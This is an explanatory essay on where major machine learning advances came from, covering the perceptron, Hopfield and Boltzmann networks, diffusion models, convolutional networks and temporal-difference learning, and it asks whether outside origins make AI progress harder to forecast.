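# Where major machine learning advances came from, and whether outside origins make progress harder to forecast

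## What counts as a machine learning advance, and what counts as outside?

Machine learning is the branch of computing that deals with programs that improve at a task by working through data. A learning program starts with a general form of rule containing adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a person wrote for the task. Most current AI, including the language models behind chatbots, is built this way. Many machine learning methods have roots in other disciplines. In his lecture *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell (2026), who helped organise the field's first workshop, names its debt to other fields as one of the main themes of its 75-year history.

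How much of machine learning's progress appears to have come from outside depends on the definitions of "advance" and "outside". An advance is a method, a piece of equipment or a dataset that let machine learning systems do something clearly better or more cheaply. This definition excludes ideas that changed how researchers thought but not what machines could do, and it includes things that aren't ideas, such as a faster chip or a large collection of labelled photographs. "Outside" is harder to define and needs some background first.

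### Learning from examples

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote one of the earliest learning programs, which played checkers. It scored a board position by taking features that Samuel had chosen, such as the number of pieces on each side, multiplying each by a number and adding up the results. The program found the right multipliers by playing against itself, and after eight to ten hours, according to Mitchell, it could beat Samuel.

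A neural network also learns multipliers, called weights, one for each connection between its many simple units. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the connection's weight, adds up the results, and sends out a signal that depends on the total. The architecture is the pattern of connections and the computation each unit performs. People usually choose it before training, which adjusts the weights example by example. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

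The unit goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). McCulloch and Pitts started from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a statement is either true or false. This let them describe nervous activity with propositional logic, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". For example, a two-input unit that fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold computes "and" if the threshold is two and "or" if it is one. They found that, for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, one can build a net that behaves as the expression describes. They did not provide a practical way for a net to learn its settings from examples.

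### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, did provide one. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a network with three kinds of unit. Sensory units react to light. They send signals through fixed, largely random connections to association units, each of which fires if its total input reaches a threshold. The association units feed response units, whose output is the machine's answer, and only this last stage changes with experience.

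In the simplest perceptron of 1958, the experimenter forced the desired response, and every active association unit gained a fixed amount of "value", a number attached to the unit. The rule that textbooks now teach comes from *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962), which attached the adjustable number to the connection, like a modern weight, and defined an error-correcting procedure. Weights change only after a wrong answer, when the weight of every active connection moves in the direction of the right answer. A weight w then becomes w + ηtx, where η is a fixed step size, t is the required answer (+1 or −1), and x is the input (1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one).

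Suppose a small perceptron must classify cards by whether they have a mark on the right (+1) or on the left (−1). It has four association units and a step size of 0.2, and it outputs +1 when the weights of the active units sum to more than zero. A card marked on the right activates units 1, 3 and 4, and a card marked on the left activates units 2 and 3.

| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Sum of active weights | Answer |
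|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand card, before correction | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 | left (wrong) |
| Same card, after adding 0.2 to weights 1, 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | right |
| Left-hand card, before correction | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | right (wrong) |
| Same card, after subtracting 0.2 from weights 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | left |

The second correction changes weight 3, which both cards use, but the right-hand card is still classified correctly: 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.1. The whole exercise takes a few additions. Rosenblatt's team used a left-or-right task in an early demonstration. According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, the weights became high on one side and low on the other, so the machine could tell which side a dot was on even in a position it hadn't been trained on.

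That last ability, generalisation, is the purpose of learning from examples, and whether a machine achieves it depends on the examples. Rosenblatt worked out what would happen if an experimenter lit random points and assigned answers to the patterns arbitrarily. The perceptron could memorise many of the patterns, but it would do no better than chance on new ones. If the patterns came from distinct classes, such as squares and circles, its accuracy on new patterns would approach its accuracy on familiar ones.

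The team also built a physical perceptron. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a machine with 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and eight response units. Each adjustable value was the position of a potentiometer, a variable resistor like a volume knob, which a small motor turned at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute under full voltage. To train the machine, an operator showed it a pattern, noted which response units were wrong, set their switches to send a correcting current, and checked every few seconds until the answers were right. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s of a researcher using a switch marked "wrong / right" to teach a perceptron to tell men from women in a similar way, and the machine misclassified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman.

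The perceptron's limits show why architecture matters. An output unit connected directly to two inputs cannot learn to fire only when exactly one input is on. It must not fire when both are off, so its threshold must be at least zero. Each weight alone must exceed that threshold, but then the two together also exceed it, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Adding an association unit that fires only when both inputs are on, and giving it a strongly negative weight, solves the problem. Rosenblatt proved that a perceptron with association units can in principle represent every classification of on-off patterns, but the proof uses one unit per possible pattern, and a 20-by-20 grid has 2 to the power 400 of them. The hard part was choosing a few useful association units by training. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book at the end of the 1960s on what single-layer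 perceptrons could not represent. In Mitchell's account, it largely stopped the work until backpropagation, a method for training several layers together, revived it in the mid-1980s.

### Four senses of "outside"

An advance can come from outside machine learning in four senses. Idea origin is the discipline where the central idea was first worked out. Person origin is the discipline where the people who made the advance had trained or worked. The institution that housed the work may belong to yet another field. The advance may also have needed an enabling technology, meaning hardware or data built for another purpose.

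Whoever codes an advance's origin has to decide which of its ideas was central, and reasonable people will sometimes decide differently. If the perceptron's central idea was its model neuron, the origin is neurophysiology and logic. Rosenblatt called his neuron "a direct descendant" of the McCulloch-Pitts one, which a neuropsychiatrist and a mathematician had produced together, as Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* relates. But one can argue that the central idea was the perceptron's novel part, a randomly wired net that organises itself through experience. For that idea, Rosenblatt's 1958 paper leans most on Donald Hebb, a psychologist who located learning in changes between nerve cells, and Friedrich Hayek, an economist who had written a book on perception.

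Person origin can also be hard to classify. Smithsonian magazine calls Rosenblatt a psychologist, while Mitchell calls him fundamentally a neuroscientist. Psychologist is the safer label, but he had collaborators, including Henry David Block, whom the Computer History Museum's *Patch panel cables from experimental neural net computer* places in Cornell's department of theoretical and applied mechanics. Rosenblatt wrote in the preface to the 1962 book that Block and another colleague, R. D. Joseph, had contributed enough to deserve co-authorship of several chapters.

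The perceptron was developed at an aeronautical laboratory. According to Rosenblatt, it had been an internal project there for more than a year before the US Office of Naval Research began supporting it in July 1957. Nothing in the theory concerns aircraft or ships, so the institution is a poor guide to the source of the ideas, although it does explain where the money and engineers came from.

The perceptron depended on enabling technology from elsewhere, at least for its evidence. The team had a purpose-built machine, the Mark I, but the Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) reported that the group had started simulating perceptrons in 1957 on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer, which worked through every connection and association unit in turn. The simulations confirmed the main predictions before the Mark I manual appeared. In 1962 Rosenblatt still thought that physical models could teach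 little that mathematics and simulation could not.

Distinguishing these senses of "outside" matters to forecasters because each calls for tracking different things. Much of what forecasters track is within machine learning, such as its papers, its test scores and the computing power its laboratories buy. Those sources may show no sign of an important idea published in a physics journal. When such an idea reaches machine learning, it might cause a capability jump, meaning a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, well above the earlier trend. Advances that depend on cheaper hardware would show up in different evidence, as would those that depend on people changing fields. Whether outside origins make forecasts worse in practice is an empirical question.

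### How much crosses over

Borrowings also differ in strength. The weakest is a loose analogy, which gives researchers an idea to try but no equations or working procedure. Hebb's influence on the perceptron was of this kind. Rosenblatt acknowledged Hebb as an inspiration but complained that he had never arrived at a model that could be used to predict behaviour, so the mathematics had to come from somewhere else. Researchers who tried to make programs learn by simulating evolution in the 1980s also began from an analogy.

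Borrowing a mathematical formalism is more substantial, because its definitions and theorems already exist and only the application is new. McCulloch and Pitts applied propositional logic to nerve cells. Rosenblatt used probability theory instead, because he argued that logic suits a net whose exact wiring is known, and that only the overall organisation of a brain is known.

The clearest outside advances are complete working methods that machine learning researchers adopted from another field. One is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Raschka, in *What are the origins of machine learning?*, traces it to Francis Galton's study of heredity in 1886. Decision trees, which classify an example by asking a series of questions about it, are nearly as clear a case. Ross Quinlan had learned about them as a doctoral student of the psychologist Earl Hunt. About fifteen years later,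 Quinlan sat in on a Stanford course where students were given a problem about a simple chess endgame. He remembered Hunt's trees and wrote a program called ID3 to build them. But Mitchell credits Quinlan with the algorithm that found useful trees, so even in this case a good part of the work came after the idea had entered machine learning.

The distinction matters because people often exaggerate how much of neural networks came from neuroscience. The analogy and the unit came from there, but computer scientists did not adopt a ready-made learning machine from neuroscientists.

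### A boundary that moved

An outsider is a researcher working on a problem in a field where they have not previously published. Before machine learning was a recognisable field, that definition fits either everyone or no one. In 1958 machine learning had no journal or conference. Rosenblatt published in *Psychological Review* and did not regard the perceptron as a contribution to artificial intelligence. He wrote in 1962 that it was "first and foremost a brain model", which inventors of pattern recognisers were free to use. The first workshop on machine learning met at Carnegie Mellon in 1980. Tom Dietterich, who attended as a student, told Mitchell that about thirty people were there and that they gave probably thirty completely different talks.

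After machine learning became a field, its boundaries kept shifting, most clearly with statistics. Mitchell finds it remarkable that machine learning researchers hardly noticed statistics for most of the 1980s. Dietterich recalls that researchers then had no settled idea of a separate test set, the examples held back to check what a program has learned. They adopted statistical methods during the 1990s, and Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor who pressed for the merger against some resistance, now describes the two subjects as sides of one coin. Some methods belonged to both fields from the start. For example, statisticians and machine learning researchers independently invented ensembles, in which many learned classifiers vote. Raschka separates the fields by technique, counting a regression solved with a formula as statistics and the same regression fitted step by step as machine learning.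 That convention is usable, but it would reclassify many advances.

The field also absorbed people from other disciplines. Rich Sutton had studied how animals learn, and he and Andrew Barto developed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward rather than from correct answers. It was a recognised subfield after their 1998 textbook. Anyone who classifies origins by today's disciplines will therefore count Sutton as an insider from the start. The same goes for Rosenblatt, since Raschka and others regard the perceptron as the first machine learning algorithm. This approach understates the share of advances that came from outside, while counting every early advance as an outside one because the field did not yet exist overstates it. It is better to classify each advance by the disciplines as they stood when the work appeared. For anything much before 1980, that means naming the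 source discipline and leaving open whether it lay outside a field that had not yet formed.

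## What did physics contribute?

Physicists have long studied how large numbers of simple parts, such as the atoms in a magnet or the molecules in a gas, behave together. Machine learning researchers borrowed their equations, mainly to store memories in a network, train networks with hidden units, and generate images. Image generation is the strongest case, but the first equations borrowed were those for magnets.

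### Memories as magnetic states

The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet. Each atom has a "spin" that points up (+1) or down (−1), and each pair of interacting spins is linked by a number called a coupling. A positive coupling lowers the energy when the two spins agree, and a negative coupling lowers it when they disagree. If positive and negative couplings are mixed at random, the spins cannot satisfy all of them, and in many arrangements no single flip lowers the energy. Physicists call such a material a spin glass.

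John Hopfield, a theoretical physicist who had moved into biology, saw that such stable arrangements could serve as memories. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network that starts from part of a stored item, or a damaged copy, and settles into the whole item. His example was finding a complete journal reference from a fragment with a misspelt name.

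In a Hopfield network every unit connects to every other, and the weight w_ij between units i and j is the same in both directions. If s_i is the state of unit i, the energy is

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ. The half is there because the sum counts each pair twice. Units update one at a time, in random order. Each adds up its weighted inputs, h_i = Σ w_ij s_j, and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. A flip changes the energy by 2s_i h_i, where s_i is the state before the flip. Since a unit flips only when its state and its input have opposite signs, this change is always negative. The energy therefore falls with every flip until no unit has reason to change.

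To store a pattern, the designer sets the weight between each pair of units to the product of their states in that pattern. For several patterns, the designer adds the products. This rule is a version of Hebb's proposal that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together. The table shows a network of four units that stores the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), first with the pattern intact and then with unit 1 flipped.

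| Pair of units | Weight | Weight × states, stored pattern | Weight × states, unit 1 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy (minus the column's sum) | | −6 | 0 |

In the damaged state, unit 1 receives 1 × 1 from unit 2 and (−1) × (−1) from each of units 3 and 4. The total is 3, so unit 1 flips back to +1 and the energy falls from 0 to −6. The inputs to the other three units already match their states, so the network repairs the pattern whatever the order of updates. The mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1) also has an energy of −6, so it is a second memory, although it was never stored. If units 1 and 2 are both flipped, the starting state is halfway between the two memories, and the first unit to update determines which one the network reaches.

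Hopfield's own units took the values 0 and 1, but the principle is the same. In his simulations of 100 units, the network almost always recalled five random patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, it recalled about half with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into something quite different. He estimated the capacity at about 0.15 patterns per unit, which is low for a network in which every unit connects to every other.

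Others had studied networks like this before Hopfield. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) lists earlier models inspired by magnetic systems, starting in 1955 and including work by Shun-ichi Amari in 1972 and William Little in 1974. Hopfield cited later papers by Amari and discussed Little's model, in which all the units update at once. His own units update at separate moments, as the energy argument requires. He pointed out that with symmetric weights, his network is mathematically identical to an Ising model. He had borrowed a formalism from physics, not just an analogy, so physicists could apply methods they already had. They later used spin-glass theory to calculate how much such a network can store.

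### Adding temperature

A Hopfield network settles into a nearby low-energy state, which suits a memory but not a search for the lowest energy of all. Physics also supplied a method for such searches. In 1953 Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues published a way to calculate the average properties of systems such as gases. Their program proposes a random change and accepts it if it lowers the energy. If the change would raise the energy by ΔE, the program accepts it with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is the temperature. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick and two colleagues applied this rule to general search problems and called the method simulated annealing. The search starts at a high temperature, where it accepts almost any change, and cools slowly, as a metalworker cools metal to remove its flaws.

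Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, added a temperature parameter to Hopfield's network. In their Boltzmann machine, a unit turns on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE is how much turning on would lower the network's energy and T is the temperature. In the four-unit example, correcting unit 1 lowers the energy by 6, so the unit takes the correct state 99.8% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 73% of the time at a temperature of 6. If the network runs long enough, it visits each overall state with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the energy of that state. This is the Boltzmann distribution, which describes physical systems in thermal equilibrium.

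The randomness made a new kind of learning possible. The training data determine the states of the machine's visible units, but not those of its hidden units. Hidden units can represent patterns that no set of pairwise connections among the visible units can. Suppose that an even number of three visible units is always on, and that every combination fitting this rule is equally common. The state of one unit then doesn't help predict the state of another unless the third is also known, so the network needs a hidden unit to capture the rule. Earlier attempts to build on the perceptron had failed to find a way to train useful hidden units.

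Ackley and his co-authors solved it with the rule

Δw_ij = ε(p_ij − p′_ij)

Here ε is a step size, p_ij is how often units i and j are on together when the visible units are fixed to the data, and p′_ij is how often they are on together when the network runs freely. If two units are on together 60% of the time with data and 40% of the time without, the weight between them rises by 0.2ε, which brings the free-running network's behaviour slightly closer to its behaviour with data. Each weight's change depends only on the two units it connects, but together the changes move the whole network towards the probabilities in the data.

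The rule works only if the network reaches equilibrium before each measurement, once with the data and once without. Ackley and colleagues demonstrated it on simple problems and admitted that their algorithm was "very slow". Most of the delay comes from a quantity physicists call the partition function, the sum of e^(−E/T) over all possible states, which is used to turn energies into probabilities. A network of 100 on-off units has 2^100 states, too many for any computer to add up, so the rule has to rely on estimates from running the network. Later researchers spent decades looking for ways around this sum.

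### Running diffusion backwards

Diffusion models are generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worked on generative models as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and had a side interest in nonequilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that have not settled into equilibrium. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) explains the connection with a drop of ink in water. The ink first forms a blob whose shape is hard to describe mathematically, then spreads until the water is evenly pale blue, which is easy to describe. If the spreading is divided into small enough steps, each one can be reversed.

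In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues applied an idea from physics to data. They gradually added noise to images until only noise remained, and trained a model to undo each step. The trained model could then turn fresh noise into new images.

The noising step, in the form that later became standard, is

x_t = √(1 − β) x_(t−1) + √β z

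where x_t is the image after t steps, β is the noise rate and z is fresh random noise with a variance of 1. The first factor shrinks the image slightly, which stops the values from growing as noise accumulates. After t steps at a constant rate, the fraction of the original signal's amplitude that remains is (1 − β) to the power t/2. At a rate of 0.02 a step, about 99% remains after one step, and 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13%, remains after 200. A pixel with a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, then contributes only about 0.07, while the noise typically has a size of about 1.

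Physics contributed mathematical ideas as well as the ink analogy. When the steps are small, the reverse of a diffusion process has the same mathematical form as the forward process, so the model has to learn only the average and spread of each reverse step. To calculate the probability the model assigns to an image, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues adapted a method in their 2015 paper related to the Jarzynski equality, a 1997 result in statistical physics. But they noted that machine learning researchers already knew the Jarzynski equality as annealed importance sampling, and their result about reversing a diffusion goes back to the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and William Feller.

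Diffusion's first results were modest. Sohl-Dickstein recalled squinting at a coloured blob and thinking it looked like a truck. Generative adversarial networks, which train one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones, had appeared in 2014 and made much better pictures. Diffusion was also slow. "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting," Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine.

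### The statistical route

A second line of work began with a problem in statistics. Some models give the probability of each data point only up to an unknown constant, the counterpart of the partition function that slowed the Boltzmann machine. In *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (2005), Aapo Hyvärinen, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, avoided this constant by working with the slope of the log density, known as the score. If a model's probability density is p(x) = q(x)/Z, where q is easy to compute and Z is the constant, then log p(x) = log q(x) − log Z. Since Z is the same for every x, it does not affect the slope. For example, a bell curve with q(x) = e^(−x²/2) has a score of −x for any value of Z.

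Score matching fits a model by making its score as close as possible to that of the data. The score of the data is unknown, but Hyvärinen proved that the mismatch equals a constant plus an average, over the data points, of quantities computed from the model alone.

Song and Ermon (2019) turned this into an image generator in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. They trained a neural network to estimate the score, which shows how to change an image to make it more probable. Their program started from random noise and moved repeatedly in the direction of the score, adding a little noise at each move. A network trained only on clean images would have had few examples to learn from that resembled the starting noise. They therefore trained theirs on images with many levels of added noise, and generated pictures by working from the highest level to the lowest.

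Song was a doctoral student at Stanford, where Sohl-Dickstein had been a postdoc, but he did not know about diffusion models until Sohl-Dickstein emailed him about the connection. This near-rediscovery is some evidence that machine learning would have reached the method without nonequilibrium thermodynamics, but not that it could have done without physics, because Song and Ermon's method also used ideas from physics. Its noisy uphill moves are Langevin dynamics, named after the physicist Paul Langevin, who published his equation in 1908, and the idea of lowering the noise came from simulated annealing.

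### From blobs to products

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) combined the two lines of research in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They used 1,000 noising steps, with a noise rate that rose from 0.0001 to 0.02, which leaves less than 1% of the signal's amplitude. Training is simple because the program can calculate the result of any number of steps at once. It picks an image and a step at random, adds the total noise for that step, and adjusts the network to predict the added noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel also showed that predicting the noise is closely equivalent to estimating the score.

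Ho and colleagues measured image quality partly by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. On a standard set of small photographs, their model scored 3.17, compared with 25.32 for Song and Ermon's method and 3.26 for the best comparable adversarial network. They also tested which of their choices mattered. Training on the objective that follows directly from the probability theory gave a score of about 13, whether the network predicted the noise or the average of the reverse step. The score fell to 3.17 only when they simplified the objective in a way that gave less weight to the easy steps, where there is very little noise. They justified this change mainly by the results. Their network also used an established architecture for images and components from the transformer, the architecture behind language models.

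Other researchers then made diffusion faster and easier to direct. In *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Jiaming Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced a method that produced good images 10 to 50 times faster with the same training procedure. In 2021 several teams used information from language models to steer diffusion with written descriptions. The well-known image generators of 2022, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and Imagen, all used some variation of Ho's method. These generators therefore combined an idea from physics, a technique from statistics and a good deal of work from within machine learning.

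People can reasonably disagree about where the central idea came from. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the 2015 paper to variational autoencoders, a machine learning method from 2013 that compresses data and reconstructs it. The 2015 paper acknowledged that its training objective was similar but attributed its framework to physics. The inventors' own account is probably the better guide to the idea's origin, because the later classification groups methods by their mathematics. By that account, the idea came from physics, but Sohl-Dickstein was already working in machine learning and had published on fitting probabilistic models in 2011.

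Diffusion was still widely used in 2025. Quanta Magazine (2025) called it the backbone of image generators such as DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and Lai and colleagues describe it as a central approach to generative modelling that is being extended to language. Much of the research they cover aims to reduce the computation it needs, for example by training a second model to reproduce in one or a few steps what the original does in many.

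### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, for discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with neural networks. The award raised the question of whether their work was physics. Skuse (2024) wrote in *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* that the year's chemistry prize, for predicting and designing proteins, was easy to connect with chemistry, but that the physics prize needed more explanation. The Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine both count as contributions from physics if we go by where the ideas came from, since their central equations come from statistical physics. Going by the researchers' backgrounds would exclude Hinton, who came from experimental psychology and AI, but not Hopfield, who had a doctorate in condensed matter physics.

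It is harder to say whether the two inventions led to today's systems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' public announcement, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), called the laureates' methods "the foundation of today's powerful machine learning". The Academy's longer scientific background supports a weaker claim, describing the Boltzmann machine as "initially of limited use". From the mid-1990s, American banks read handwritten digits on cheques with networks that learned by backpropagation. Hinton also helped to establish that method, but it needs no energy function or temperature.

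The best argument for the Boltzmann machine's importance comes from the 2000s, when many researchers thought that networks with many densely connected layers were impossible to train. Hinton found a much faster, approximate way to train a restricted version of the machine, in which connections run only between visible and hidden units. In 2006 Hinton, Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used these restricted machines to train a deep network one layer at a time. Its error rate on handwritten digits was below the 1.5% of the best general-purpose networks trained by backpropagation, and slightly below the 1.4% of support vector machines, a rival method. Backpropagation could then fine-tune networks prepared in this way. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, other methods later matched the results without this preparation.

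Diffusion may also descend from the Boltzmann machine. Lai and colleagues trace the score-based route back to the 1985 paper through models that assign an energy to each data point. The link is real but fairly loose. Score matching addresses the same problem of the unknown constant, but Song and Ermon chose not to derive their scores from an energy function because that would have required extra computation.

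On this evidence, the Boltzmann machine contributed more to the development of current systems than the Hopfield network did. The Hopfield network helped neural network research grow in the 1980s, but today's language models and image generators do not store patterns by its rule. The Boltzmann machine helped researchers train deep networks for a few years when they had few alternatives. They later replaced it, but that does not show they could have done without it at the time. Neither invention is as fundamental to current systems as backpropagation.

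### Physicists in machine learning

Physicists sometimes also bring skills and problems to machine learning, rather than a theory. Symmetry's *A collaborative ecosystem* gives several examples. In the 1960s the physicist Paul Hough invented a method for finding particle tracks in photographs, and computer scientists later used it to help computers identify objects in images. In 2016 Phil Harris of MIT and his colleagues needed to decide within a billionth of a second which particle collisions were worth keeping. They found no machine learning software fast enough, so they wrote their own, which runs trained models on reprogrammable chips. The car industry later became interested in the software, mainly because it used little power.

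Physicists have had a larger influence inside AI companies, where several helped write the papers on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. These examples show that some physicists have moved into machine learning and contributed to it, but not how many have moved or how much of the field's progress they account for, and Symmetry gives no counts. Thea Aarrestad, a particle physicist at ETH Zurich, told the magazine that almost every physics graduate student's thesis now includes some machine learning. A physicist who joins an AI laboratory after such a thesis may already have published on machine learning, and would then not count as an outsider.

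## What did neuroscience and psychology contribute?

Machine learning researchers have taken ideas from both neuroscience and psychology, though seldom anything as complete as the equations they took from physics. Most accounts of this influence include convolutional networks, which recognise images, and temporal-difference learning, which predicts future rewards. Both methods have documented links to research on animals, but people disagree about how much of each method came from that research.

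### From the visual cortex to the convolutional network

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single nerve cells in the visual cortex of cats. Each cell reacted only to light in a small part of the visual field, its receptive field. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959) reported that many receptive fields had a region where light made the cell fire more, next to a region where light made it fire less. Such a cell, now called a simple cell, responds best to a bar or edge in one place and at one angle. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962) described a second type, complex cells, which respond to an edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells.

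Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer, built this arrangement into a neural network called the neocognitron, published in 1980. It alternates two kinds of layer. Units in the first kind detect small features such as edges, as simple cells do. Units in the second kind respond when any of several neighbouring detectors is active, as complex cells do, so their response changes little when the picture shifts slightly. Later layers combine these signals to detect larger shapes. The neocognitron learned its features without being given correct answers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a related network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, calls theirs the first practical convolutional network.

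### Weight sharing

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Suppose a row of pixels has the brightness values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and a filter with two weights subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The results are 0, 1, 0, 0, with the 1 marking the edge. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the results become 0, 0, 1, 0, so the same filter detects the edge in both places. A unit that takes the largest of the four results gives 1 each time, so its output doesn't depend on where the edge is.

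Sharing weights also leaves far fewer to learn. In an image of 16 × 16 pixels, a 5 × 5 filter fits in 12 × 12 = 144 positions, so a layer with ten filters has 1,440 units. The table shows the number of weights in that layer under three designs, excluding the units' thresholds.

| Design | Weights per unit | Different weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit connects to the whole image | 256 | 368,640 |
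| Each unit connects to one patch, with its own weights | 25 | 36,000 |
| Each unit connects to one patch, and units with the same filter share weights | 25 | 250 |

Limiting each unit to a patch cuts the number of weights about tenfold. Sharing cuts it by a further factor of 144.

The cat recordings support Fukushima's use of local patches, but not his use of identical copies of each detector across the image. Gershman reread the 1959 paper and found that the cells' receptive fields varied. They ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field in width. Some had flanks of unequal size, and others had only two regions side by side. Thirty-six of the cells responded to only one eye, and nine responded to either eye.

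Variety alone doesn't contradict weight sharing, because a convolutional layer can contain many different filters. Weight sharing assumes only that the same set of filters appears at every position. Hubel and Wiesel later found, in 1974, that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze, which is the clearer counterexample. Fukushima did not cite this finding. Gershman concludes that convolutional networks made biologically implausible assumptions from the start, and that these assumptions proved very important in practice.

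The remaining biological contribution is still substantial. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) traces the filtering and pooling of visual signals, and the stacking of such layers in a hierarchy, to the recordings. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* also credits signal processing and gradient-based optimisation, the family of training methods that includes backpropagation, as sources. The convolutional network's layout is best credited to visual neuroscience, and its shared weights and training to engineering.

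The transfer lag is the number of years between the first statement of an outside idea and its first large effect on AI capability. Here it was about 30 years if reading postcodes counts as a large effect, and more than 50 if the first large effect was AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, suggest that part of the delay came from how neuroscientists are trained. Funders support that training mainly to improve human health and to understand the brain, so few neuroscientists learn to build machines. A forecaster could have read about simple and complex cells in 1962, but could not have told from the recordings when computers would be able to use the findings.

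### Animal conditioning and temporal-difference learning

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. A dog that hears a bell before every meal begins to salivate at the bell. If a light then repeatedly comes on before the bell, the dog may begin to respond to the light too, even when no food follows in those trials. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and theories in which animals learn only when the food arrives have trouble explaining it.

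Sutton and Barto, who developed reinforcement learning, published a paper on conditioning in 1981. Hassabis and colleagues single out second-order conditioning as particularly relevant to what followed. In temporal-difference learning, a prediction does not wait for the final outcome. It moves towards the prediction that comes next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the future reward predicted in the current situation s, r is any reward that arrives, and s′ is the next situation. The step size α sets how fast predictions change, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error.

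Suppose the bell already has a value of 0.8 from earlier meals, the light has a value of 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The light comes on and the bell follows, but no food arrives. When the bell sounds, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72, so the light's value rises by half of that, to 0.36, even though there was no food. When nothing follows the bell, the error is −0.8 and the bell's value falls to 0.4. If the food never returns, both values eventually fade.

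The same rule suits a program that plays a long game, because the program can update its estimate of a position after the next move instead of waiting until the game ends. Hassabis and colleagues credit temporal-difference methods and related techniques with producing expert play in backgammon and Go.

Gershman compared two of Sutton and Barto's publications on conditioning, a 1981 paper and a 1990 book chapter, to find out whether the conditioning data led to temporal-difference learning. Both rest on largely the same experiments, but only the second uses the algorithm. If the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, he argues, they would probably have found the algorithm in 1981. They spent the years between working out what problem a learning agent has to solve. Earlier programs had used similar procedures with some success, but nobody understood why they worked or failed. Sutton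 and Barto had the right framework for explaining the animals' behavior only after they had solved the engineering problem.

This is good evidence that the data did not determine the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that Sutton and Barto would have found the algorithm without the data, because a puzzle can guide research for years before anyone solves it. Hassabis and colleagues say the method's development was "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning, and Gershman agrees that this research provided some inspiration. The simplest reading of both accounts is that the puzzle came from psychology, while the solution also drew on engineering, including dynamic programming, a control theory method for planning a sequence of decisions.

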